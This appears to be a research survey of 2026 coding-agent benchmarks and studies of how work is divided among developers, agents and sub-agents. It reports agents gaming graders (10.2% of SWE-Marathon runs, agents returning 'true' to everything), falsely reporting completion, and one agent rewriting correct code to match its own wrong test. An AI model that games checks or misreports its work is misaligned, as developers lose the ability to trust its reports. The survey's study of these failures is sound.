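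Maintainers still accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one comparison that found this within the same popular projects. In another, maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than pull requests the same developers wrote themselves. The paper also cites a finding that larger changes are merged less often. That fits the advice to give agents small pieces of work, although larger changes are usually harder too.

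### A feature in an existing system

DeepSWE, a set of 113 feature requests for existing open-source projects, leaves more to the agent. The reference solutions average 1,670 lines, in projects of about 67,000 lines. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 90 of these tasks in October 2026. Success rates ranged from 51.1% for Qwen 3.8 Flash to 72.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At least one cheaper model had submitted faulty work as finished on each of the 90 tasks, so they are probably harder than the rest.

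The tasks in LoLBench are larger and leave more decisions to the agent. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an enhancement proposal, a document in which an open-source community describes a substantial change before anyone writes it. One well-known proposal was for a new parser for CPython, the standard implementation of Python. On average, the proposals are 5,000 words long, the systems have 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers who made the changes edited about 5,500 lines in 65 files. A proposal explains the intent and the high-level design, but the agent has to work out where in the code to make the change. On average, the text names only 7.3% of the classes that had to change.

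Peng and colleagues tried 28 combinations of model and harness. The best, with Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, and the median was 2%. Even the best combination finished only 26.3% of the separate features in the proposals, so the failures weren't mostly near misses. Agents spent most of their early steps searching for the relevant code but still missed much of it, changing between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human solution had changed. In the invoicing service, a similar mistake would be to update the invoices and the PDF but overlook the revenue report.

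Peng and colleagues then gave three of the agents the same proposals with two additions taken from the human solution, a list of files and a description of the interfaces:

| Agent | Proposal alone | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

This result comes closest of any here to testing the developer's choice, because the agents, tasks and tests stayed the same while somebody else made part of the design. It supports leaving the architecture to the developer. With the design, DeepSeek's model, at about 90 cents a task, did slightly better than Opus 5, at about $15, did without it. But the design came from a known working solution, and a developer who writes the interfaces in advance may get them wrong. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the exact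 names that the hidden tests used. Even with this help, the best agent failed two thirds of the tasks.

### Whole programs

The best results are much higher for building an entire program than for adding to one, even though building one might seem harder. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent receives an empty folder, a description of what the program must do, and a contract that fixes the names and behaviour of its public functions and commands. The agent chooses everything behind that interface. One task is to write a library that reads configuration files. The library must let the calling program have decimal numbers converted exactly, so that 0.1 never passes through floating point, and hidden tests check this.

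In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17 tasks, taking 4 hours 13 minutes altogether and costing about $81. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The two lowest-ranked models solved one each.

Several features make these programs easier than they look. The first 11 tasks recreate popular libraries that the models have very likely seen in training. No other code depends on the new program yet, so the agent can't break any. The contract already specifies the interface, the part of the design that other people's code will rely on. A developer could hand over work like this and still follow Zechner's advice. It is more like a larger version of the exchange-rate function than like the one-line invoicing request.

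In ProgramBench, the agent gets no such contract. Zeng and colleagues describe the task as rebuilding a program from only its compiled version and documentation, using any language. Hidden tests check the copy's behaviour. The original can serve as a reference, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, several of which also involve reproducing existing software, but at a scale that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. These include a C compiler written in Rust and checked against GCC, a Rust version of Kubernetes (which manages programs across many servers), and working imitations of Slack and Excel. The agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task. In June 2026, none of 13 setups succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are several generations behind those in Zero2Repo.

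Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures from half of the task families. In 42% of them the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Almost all showed signs of weak checking, so the agent might have found the defect before submitting if it had tested its code better. Working longer didn't help much. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed 8.3% of the time, against 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest.

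In 10.2% of the 1,300 runs, the agent submitted something designed to fool the grader instead of doing the work. GPT-5.5 did this in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The graders caught every case the audit found, but only because Desai and colleagues had built several layers of protection against cheating. A developer who writes a few acceptance tests for a large job has no such protection. McCarthy's team discovered this when its agents returned "true" to everything.

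### Chains of requests on the agent's own code

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at the company Klavis AI tested how well agents handle the changes a program needs after it is finished. They used 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, for a total of 574 requests. The agent starts each new request from the code it left after the previous one, and nobody repairs that code in between. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it to versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 in turn.

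The steps are large jobs in themselves, with a budget of two to four hours each. In the PHP task, the reference solution to the first step is about 37,000 lines long. About half of the chains start from an existing codebase and half from nothing or a bare skeleton. To pass a step, the code must pass every check, and most steps also include checks of earlier behaviour. To solve a chain, the agent must pass every step. Each of nine models attempted every chain four times:

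| Model | Steps passed | Chains solved | Chains solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
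| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Of the 69 chains, 38 were not solved by any model. The confidence interval for the top score runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so the order of the two Claude models is only weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Solve rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Across all models, agents solved 15.0% of the chains that made existing libraries faster and 13.9% of those that moved old projects to newer technology, but only 5.1% of those that added features release by release and 2.9% of those that followed successive versions of a standard. Early design decisions can do the most harm in the last group. For example, Lua 5.3 introduces a separate integer type that changes some numerical results. An interpreter designed around a single kind of number has to change wherever it does arithmetic, much as the invoicing service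 must once an amount can be in yen.

Many chains failed early. In the first fifth of a chain, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in 54.7% of cases. That share was 19.2% in the last fifth. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of the steps that followed a failed one.

That gap overstates the damage from inherited mistakes, because part of it comes from differences between models and between chains. Strong models on easy chains pass many steps in a row, and weak models on hard chains fail many in a row, even if no step affects the next. The results for Opus 5.5 show how uneven the chains are. It solved 18.5% of all chains, but if it had passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would have solved only about 1% of chains of the median length, eight steps.

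### Inherited errors or harder steps?

Later steps can also be inherently harder. One chain follows 14 versions of the rules of Ethereum, a blockchain network. Of the 36 runs, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps. Only three to six passed each of the last three, which introduced new kinds of transactions and cryptography. More runs passed the final step than the one before it, so at least some agents succeeded after a failure.

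Separating the two causes requires giving an agent the same step twice, once on its own earlier code and once on correct code. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work, but *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does it. The paper divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes with one purpose. In the isolated version, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous version, it builds on its own code from earlier milestones.

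The main score is the harmonic mean of two proportions, so a very low value for either pulls it down. The first is the proportion of required new tests that the agent makes pass. The second is the proportion of improvements among all the test results the agent changes, which falls when the agent breaks things that used to work. Models scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but the best continuous score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

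The milestones were the same in both versions, so harder steps can't explain the difference. Agents kept adding new features at an almost constant pace, but they broke more and more of the old ones and didn't repair them. No model completed more than 13.4% of the milestones without a failing test, and most of those came early. Some of the drop may arise because the project's developers wrote each change to fit their own code, and an equally good design by the agent might not suit that change as well.

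Single-step results were also too optimistic on two other benchmarks. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 tasks with 227 rounds of changing and sometimes conflicting requirements. Only two of 13 agents earned more than half the credit, and the agents ranked differently than they did on single rounds. Zeng and colleagues report that performance also declined as work accumulated in SWE-STEPS, which chains pull requests in Python projects.

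The continuous version resembles a developer sending six requests in a row without looking at the results, while the isolated version resembles checking each piece and fixing every error before the next request. A real developer would miss some errors, so the difference between 38% and more than 80% is a rough upper limit on how much checking between pieces could help with the models of early 2026.

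What the developer does after finding an error matters too. The retries in the six-step calculation assumed that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The DeepSWE experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this is true only if the agent starts again from clean code. Besides the clean runs, they gave each agent the same request with the code that another model had left after wrongly declaring the task finished. The agents didn't know that the earlier attempt had failed:

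| Model | Clean code | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The inherited code looked nearly complete, and in the median case it already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents inspected the earlier changes in every run but mostly accepted them, and never discarded them to start again. In 59% to 88% of their failures, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from clean code. In one run, Gemini read the inherited changes, ran the project's tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature.

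A developer who finds a bad attempt should therefore probably undo it before repeating the request. Telling the agent exactly what is wrong might work as well or better, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. The inherited work also came from another model's attempt at the same task, which differs somewhat from an agent building a new feature on its own older mistakes.

### Reports of completion

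Agents seldom fail because they run out of time in Multi-step SWE. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its budget. Zeng and colleagues had a model classify 2,157 final reports to find out why agents stopped:

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports completion and mentions no shortcoming | 52% |
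| Names a failing check or missing feature, but stops anyway | 26% |
| Gives no final report | 19% |
| Cites the time limit | 3% |

An unqualified report of completion gives the developer little evidence that a step succeeded. Steps reported this way still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's unqualified reports were more useful but still wrong 26% of the time, against a failure rate of 43% across all its steps. Grok 4.7's were wrong 82% of the time. The two Claude models named a gap in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, more often than any other model. Agents that named a problem and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left.

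An agent can report success falsely without intending to deceive. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and the tests an agent writes contain the same misunderstandings as its code. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that calculates the layout of web pages. The program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two layouts with floating elements, while the hidden tests included 22.

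Successful runs compared the program with an independent reference more often than failed ones did. In a task that moved an old application to newer software, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade, which changed how the application answered two web requests. One compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade. The other didn't make that comparison and failed the task. For the invoicing service, the accountant's ten invoices and last year's reports can serve as the reference, but only for the cases they cover.

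Sometimes the agent saw the evidence and dismissed it. Qwen 3.8 Max put two arguments in the wrong order in a test it wrote for a mail server, then changed the correct code to match the test, even though the official description of the protocol was in its workspace. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous version did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. A developer who reads only the final message would see neither mistake.

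### Why these rates aren't one scale

The table lists the best reported rates in rough order of how much the agent must decide and how long it must live with its decisions:

| Task | Model and date | Success rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One performance fix in a real project, *Merged, Not Measured* | Several agents, since May 2025 | A maintainer merges it | 53–69% a month |
| A feature in an existing project (DeepSWE, 90 tasks), Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, October 2026 | Every hidden test passes | 72.2% |
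| A design proposal in a large system (LoLBench), Peng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, autumn 2026 | Every hidden test passes | 14% |
| A whole program from a full specification (Zero2Repo), Yang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Every hidden test passes | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| A project of 40 to 400 expert hours (SWE-Marathon), Desai and colleagues | 13 setups, June 2026 | Tests, and sometimes speed or usability checks | Under 30% |
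| Successive milestones on the agent's own code (SWE-Milestone), Deng and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026 | Every test for the milestone passes | 13.4% of milestones |
| A chain of 5 to 15 requests (Multi-step SWE), Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Every step passes | 18.5% of chains |

The rows differ in models, time limits and graders, and the harness also affects the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 Zero2Repo tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, though some of that gap could be luck because each task was run only once. Results differ more between kinds of work. In Codex, the same model solved 88% of the Zero2Repo tasks but 6.9% of the chains in Multi-step SWE.

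None of the benchmarks varies autonomy alone. An experiment that did would give the same model the same job twice, once as a single request and once as pieces that a person had designed and checked, and would count the person's time. Peng and colleagues varied how much of the design the agent received, but the agent still did each job in one go. Deng and colleagues varied the starting code, but no developer had to produce the correct version.

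Strict scoring also makes very different failures look the same. Of the 121 Zero2Repo submissions that failed the hidden tests, 95 passed at least 90% of them. One of GPT-6 Astra's two failures passed 505 of 507 tests. Another 51 runs scored zero without a complete set of test results, mostly because the agent ran out of time or never submitted anything. The pass mark can matter as much as the choice of model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit on 46 long tasks, many of them outside software. The best model, Grok 4.5, succeeded on 28.3% of the tasks when the pass mark was 95% of the credit and on 19.6% when it was full credit. Across 17 models, 90 runs earned between 75% and 95% of the credit, and 50 earned more.

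Much of the code that failed the speed-improvement steps in Multi-step SWE would still have been useful to a team that only wanted faster software. To pass one of these steps, an agent had to write code that ran faster than the reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps of this kind, the code produced correct results but wasn't fast enough.

One-shot delegation could be more attractive than its failure rate makes it look, because some failed attempts are nearly correct and may be quick to repair. In the invoicing calculation, one request takes 80 minutes plus any repairs, and six requests take 138 minutes. The single request is therefore faster even if the agent fails every time, as long as each repair takes less than 58 minutes. But to repair an attempt that fails 2 of 507 tests, a developer needs to know which 2 failed, and in ordinary work nobody has the hidden tests. The repair time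 also depends on the cause, which may be one forgotten rule or a way of storing money that can't represent yen.

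## Who divides the work: developers, or the agent itself

Benchmarks leave out the developer, who may know a project well enough to divide a job better than an agent would. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Sharp Tools* (2025). In early 2025 they watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In sessions of about an hour, the developers worked on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to before.

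Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once, and others delegated it one subtask at a time. Those who delegated by subtask succeeded on 83% of issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. Dividing the work also took more effort. Developers who did so wrote an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for the others, and read existing code themselves on 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15.

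An issue counted as solved if the developer was happy to submit the code, in some cases after further tests. By this standard developers solved 16 of 29 issues, leaving out four that they abandoned for outside reasons. Kumar and colleagues also compared other habits:

| What the developer did | Solved when they did | Solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent expert knowledge | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
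| Wrote some code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Expert knowledge here means information the agent couldn't have got from the issue or the error messages, such as the version limits a project normally sets. The figure for handwritten code partly reflects developers finishing the job themselves, though usually they only edited the agent's code.

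### Why 83% against 38% is weak evidence

The developers chose their own strategies, so the gap may come from differences in the people or the issues rather than the strategy. One developer trusted the agent with a self-contained issue but guided it through anything that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, developers used incremental delegation on the harder issues, and its real advantage is larger than the measured gap. But a developer can divide an issue only after working out roughly what the solution involves, and someone who has done that would probably do better with either strategy. Developers who divided the work included expert knowledge in 64% of their prompts for code changes, against 47% for those who didn't. They may have succeeded because they told the agent more, which they could also have done in a single request.

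The paper doesn't give the number of issues behind the two headline rates, and its other figures don determine it. If the 16 successes came from two separate groups, the rates would have to be 10 of 12 issues and 6 of 16. But Kumar and colleagues describe 18 issues as incremental and left out only four issues altogether, so the rates must use a different grouping or count some issues under both strategies. Overlap is plausible because some developers began with the whole issue and switched to smaller steps when the result was incomplete.

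Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn against generalising. If the counts were 10 of 12 and 6 of 16, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 2% chance of a gap at least that large when strategy makes no difference. The equivalent figure for the expert knowledge gap is about 19%. Both calculations treat every issue as independent, although some developers contributed several. Chance is still a smaller worry for the headline result than the fact that nobody assigned the strategies.

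The study also didn't test one-shot delegation at its best, because developers rarely discarded a bad attempt. They rejected the agent's changes only 10% of the time and returned to an earlier point in the conversation on 15% of issues. An advocate of handing over the whole goal would have thrown the attempt away, improved the request and started again. The DeepSWE experiment with inherited code suggests that starting again matters a great deal.

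Only three of the 19 developers had used Cursor before, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is many generations old. An issue that developers had to divide in early 2025 may be a single step for a current agent. Kumar and colleagues expect their findings to last because people change more slowly than models. That argument is reasonable for findings about habits, but not for success rates.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the result or compared the two strategies in a randomised study. *Agentic Much?* (2026) restates the result without retesting it. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how much autonomy they grant, and *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) is a survey about who should do each part of the work, but surveys can't show which division succeeds more often. Park and colleagues watched developers use newer agents, but each developer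 brought a different task.

### A more autonomous tool

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on a related question, whether people do better with a more autonomous tool. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. Copilot suggested code that the students mostly had to run themselves, while OpenHands could run commands and correct its own mistakes. Each student did one type of task with both tools, either analyzing data, adding a feature or fixing a bug.

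Students got 60% of tasks right with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of a student's time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. Including the time the agent spent working, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the students gained free time but didn't finish sooner. The time figures are less reliable than the success rates because they come from about twelve successful students with the agent and five with Copilot.

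This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' findings, because an agent can be much more useful than code suggestions and still benefit from a developer's guidance. With both tools, the students typically pasted in the whole task description, so the experiment provides little evidence about dividing work. Much of the agent's advantage came from handling chores such as installing the right software versions, which took one student about eight minutes with Copilot. Chen and colleagues picked tasks that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation, so the students' feedback probably contributed to the 60%.

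The students saved effort but may have lost some understanding. A small majority (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On balance, they preferred to keep using Copilot.

### Agents that hand out the pieces

An agent that divides its own work can give the pieces to sub-agents that run at the same time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, published in October, tested whether this helps. They took 354 tasks and ran each one with and without sub-agents in three products: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (running Opus 5) and Kimi Code (running Kimi K3). The 2,124 runs cost over $20,000. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved without sub-agents and then with them:

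| Kind of task | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one issue (SWE-bench Verified) | 100 | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| Rewrite existing code in another language (RepoZero) | 150 | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| Build a project from a written specification (NL2Repo) | 26 | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| Rebuild a program from its compiled version (ProgramBench) | 50 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
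| Do a series of dependent pieces of work (LoopsBench) | 28 | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |
| All tasks | 354 | 41.2% → 43.5% | 46.3% → 34.5% | 43.8% → 38.4% |

Overall, using sub-agents changed the share of tasks solved by between -11.9 percentage points, for Claude Code, and +2.3, for Codex. Only the losses, for Claude Code and Kimi Code, were statistically significant. Agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as they did without sub-agents. Codex, the only agent that solved more tasks, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task, up from 7.7 million.

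Sub-agents did not help on single issues, where there is little to divide, and helped most on the longest tasks. Claude Code's 14-point gain on LoopsBench amounts to only four of 28 tasks, but the share of hidden tests passed shows a similar pattern. Averaged over the three agents, sub-agents lowered that share by 8.3 points on RepoZero, left it unchanged on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. These benchmarks are listed from the smallest programs to the largest, although they differ in other ways too.

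Working in parallel didn't usually save time. Runs with sub-agents took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, sub-agents cut the time by at least a fifth in only 46.

### Twenty sub-agents and a 40-minute deadline

A sensible division of work can still fail, as it did in one run by Kimi Code. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences, and could compare its version with the original.

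The main agent first wrote the code that all the commands would share, including a reader for sequence files. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, giving each one its own files, the shared interface and instructions to compare its output with the original. All 20 started within 11 seconds. A careful developer would divide the work in much the same way.

Then the main agent waited for all 20 to finish. It assumed they had two hours, although the whole task had less than 23 minutes left. Two sub-agents reported success, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but Kimi Code's design makes the main agent wait for the whole batch. The other 18 stopped at the deadline. Five of them had already saved their code, but the sub-agent responsible for a central command, also called seq, had written nothing. No agent had combined the pieces or tested the whole program. It compiled and passed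 92 of 440 tests.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found coordination problems in 650 of them. They sorted 804 instances into four categories:

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task badly | 28.5% | Kimi Code gave out five parts of a library but not its core module, and the result passed no tests |
| Managing sub-agents badly | 29.0% | The main agent waits past the deadline, as with seqtk |
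| Losing information between agents | 9.3% | One sub-agent's function returns a number, while another's tests expect text |
| Interfering with shared files | 33.2% | A Codex sub-agent replaces the main agent's working file with a different version |

The agents tended to fail in different ways. Among Codex's problems, 62.9% involved agents writing to the same files. Claude Code more often took on too many parallel activities. Kimi Code once sent 17 sub-agents to study how a program that highlights log files behaves, but assigned none to write the replacement, which passed 0 of 785 tests. Not every problem ruined the run. In the case of the replaced file, the main agent noticed the change and reconciled the versions, and the result passed.

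In the invoicing job, one sub-agent might return amounts in pence while another writes a PDF function that expects pounds. The developer, working in six requests, avoids this by settling the money type first. The seqtk agent took the same precaution but still failed, because it didn't check progress between handing out the work and the deadline.

When sub-agents helped, the main agent used their work. In one NL2Repo task, eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. In a ProgramBench task, Codex and a sub-agent each built a version of the same game environment. Codex combined the better parts and passed 292 of 391 tests, while its attempt without sub-agents didn't compile. In other tasks, a sub-agent checked an assumption and found a mistake in time for the main agent to fix it.

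### More time and newer models

The deadlines may make these results worse than they would be in ordinary use. On ProgramBench, runs by Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged 39 to 40 minutes and passed under 2% of the tests with or without sub-agents. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, allowed up to four hours. They let Codex decide how many sub-agents to use on 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, and repeated the test with three successive models.

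Sub-agents then raised the share of tests passed slightly each time, by 1.2 to 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.2 times the cost. On NL2Repo the gain was about 3 points at 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well. The gain is also small compared with the random variation between runs, since two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. In a smaller repeat in Claude Code with Opus 5.5, the gain was similar on ProgramBench, at 4.7 points for 3.1 times the cost, but there was none on NL2Repo.

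The benefit was larger on hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues wanted to know why. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent tended to stop as soon as its own narrow checks passed. While rebuilding a database tool, for instance, it never tested the program with a database connected. They therefore added a sentence to its instructions, telling it to try out the original program's whole public interface, record the results and check them all before finishing. They compared this with sub-agents on 16 hard tasks:

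| Model | Tests passed by a single agent | Gain from sub-agents | Extra cost | Gain from the added sentence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 275% | 6.7 points | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 291% | 0.8 points | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 176% | −1.5 points | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the average gain at a small part of the cost. But the median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent worked longer before stopping and left less for sub-agents to add. At least part of the apparent benefit of dividing the work came from checking it more.

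The instruction helps only when the agent has something to compare its work with. On four NL2Repo tasks, which come with only a written description, telling the agent to check every example in the specification lowered its score. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites another experiment, in which instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the success rate by at most 2.6 points.

Sub-agents also start with an empty conversation. To test whether this alone helps, Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and had the work continue either in the same session or in a new session every three hours. Work in the fresh sessions progressed faster over the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the agent in the old session spent an hour on the one item still open in its notes, while the agents in the fresh sessions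 reread the manual and found other faults. A developer who opens a new session for each of the six invoicing requests may get some of this benefit, but starting fresh helps less when sessions are much shorter.

Even in long runs, an agent dividing the work could leave a necessary part unassigned. When Codex built an interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The libraries for debugging and for pausing functions needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that a single agent working alone passed and the group failed.

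### Which tasks can be divided

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's steps as a network, in which one step depends on an earlier one if forgetting the earlier one would noticeably worsen the agent's next action. It defines a good place to divide the work as a bridge edge, a link whose removal splits the network into separate parts. In the invoicing job, the exchange-rate function is close to this ideal, because the agent only needs to know how to call it to do the rest of the work. The choice of money format is hard to separate, because almost every later step depends on it.

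Cutting at bridge edges should save tokens, because an agent rereads its history at every step. If each earlier step costs one unit to reread, a job of *T* steps costs:

T(T − 1)/2

A 60-step job therefore uses 1,770 units. Six separate 10-step jobs use 6 × 45 = 270 units. If each job after the first carries one result from the previous job through all its steps, that adds 50, for a total of 320.

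In practice, token use usually rises, as the sub-agent studies found. The calculation assumes that somebody knows how best to divide the task before work starts and that no agent rereads what another has already read. It also ignores the summaries that shorten long sessions. A developer who knows the code may be able to predict how to divide the task, but an agent often discovers this only while working on it.

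Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three general-purpose methods for dividing work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, and the three methods solved 67.5% to 71.5%. All three also did worse on NL2Repo. On everyday assistant tasks, whose parts are less tightly connected, two of the three beat the single agent. Yuan and colleagues' own method creates a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. It roughly matched a single agent on the two coding benchmarks, so its main benefit for code was avoiding the other methods' lower scores. On the everyday tasks, it raised the score from 53.6% to 71.8%.

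None of these studies compares a developer's division of a job with an agent's division of it. Kumar and colleagues compared developers who divided the work with those who didn't, and the sub-agent studies compared agents that could delegate work with agents that couldn't. The results are consistent with developers dividing work better than agents do, but also with neither way of dividing it making much difference once someone checks the result.

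### Steps programmed in advance

A third possibility is a fixed workflow, in which a person programs the sequence of steps and the model decides only what to do within each one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, Agentless, which repaired bugs by finding the faulty code, writing a fix, and then validating it. At the time, this worked better than letting an agent plan its own repair.

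Stronger models have weakened that case. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal agent loop, has a reported score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents no longer seem to need a prescribed sequence of steps for single fixes.

Fixed steps can still help when one model has to direct another. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a manager model wrote analyses, plans and reviews, and a worker model acted on them. The pair succeeded on 62% of tasks when a program controlled when to change phases, and on 53% when the manager had to decide when to stop exploring and commit to a fix. The paper attributes the gap to models not being good at managing such transitions. Kimi Code's 17 investigators would fit that explanation, since a fixed workflow would at least have moved on to writing the program.

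Putting the steps in a prompt constrains an agent less than programming them. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines coding agents whose instructions contain a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Some agents reordered the steps, or found the code and submitted a change without reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

Outside coding, fixed workflows remain common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found them in 16 of 20 case studies. One insurance system, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In tests mostly on tasks that don't involve programming, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) found that well-designed workflows were often more accurate than agent loops with the same tools, and that the loops used more computation. Such work repeats, so a workflow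 designed once can be used many times. Adding the first foreign currency to the invoicing service happens only once, but a fixed workflow might suit the tenth, because by then the firm knows which files change and which tests to run.

Some tools combine the approaches. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) describes how GitHub's Spec Kit fixes four phases (specification, plan, tasks and implementation) but lets an agent do the work in each, leaving documents that a person can review between phases. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the agent chooses the steps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it writes a script for the particular task, and a separate program then runs the script and starts the sub-agents. The steps are fixed once the script is running. Li and colleagues were testing this feature when Claude Code solved 11.9 points fewer tasks, so moving the plan into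 a program doesn't help if the plan is poor.

A person can also decide in advance who does what and leave the order of the steps open. *Delegent* (2026) gives Claude Code a standing rule that cheaper sub-agents may investigate the code and run tests, but only the main agent may change it. The main agent must also verify any fact from a sub-agent before relying on it. This addresses the problem of overwritten files in Li and colleagues' list, since only one agent edits the code. In the invoicing job, sub-agents could search for every place that handles money and run the accountant's ten invoices, while the main agent made all the changes.

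## How good the designs that agents choose are

An agent that receives a whole goal also decides how to structure the program, even if it gives some of the pieces to sub-agents. Most of the success rates so far come from tests, which check whether a program does what someone wants today but not how much work the next change will take.

### A fault that passes every test

Suppose the agent working on the one-line invoicing request stores amounts as floating-point numbers, so 70.40 is stored slightly off. The service rounds every amount to two decimal places before printing it, which hides the error, so the accountant's three example invoices all come out right.

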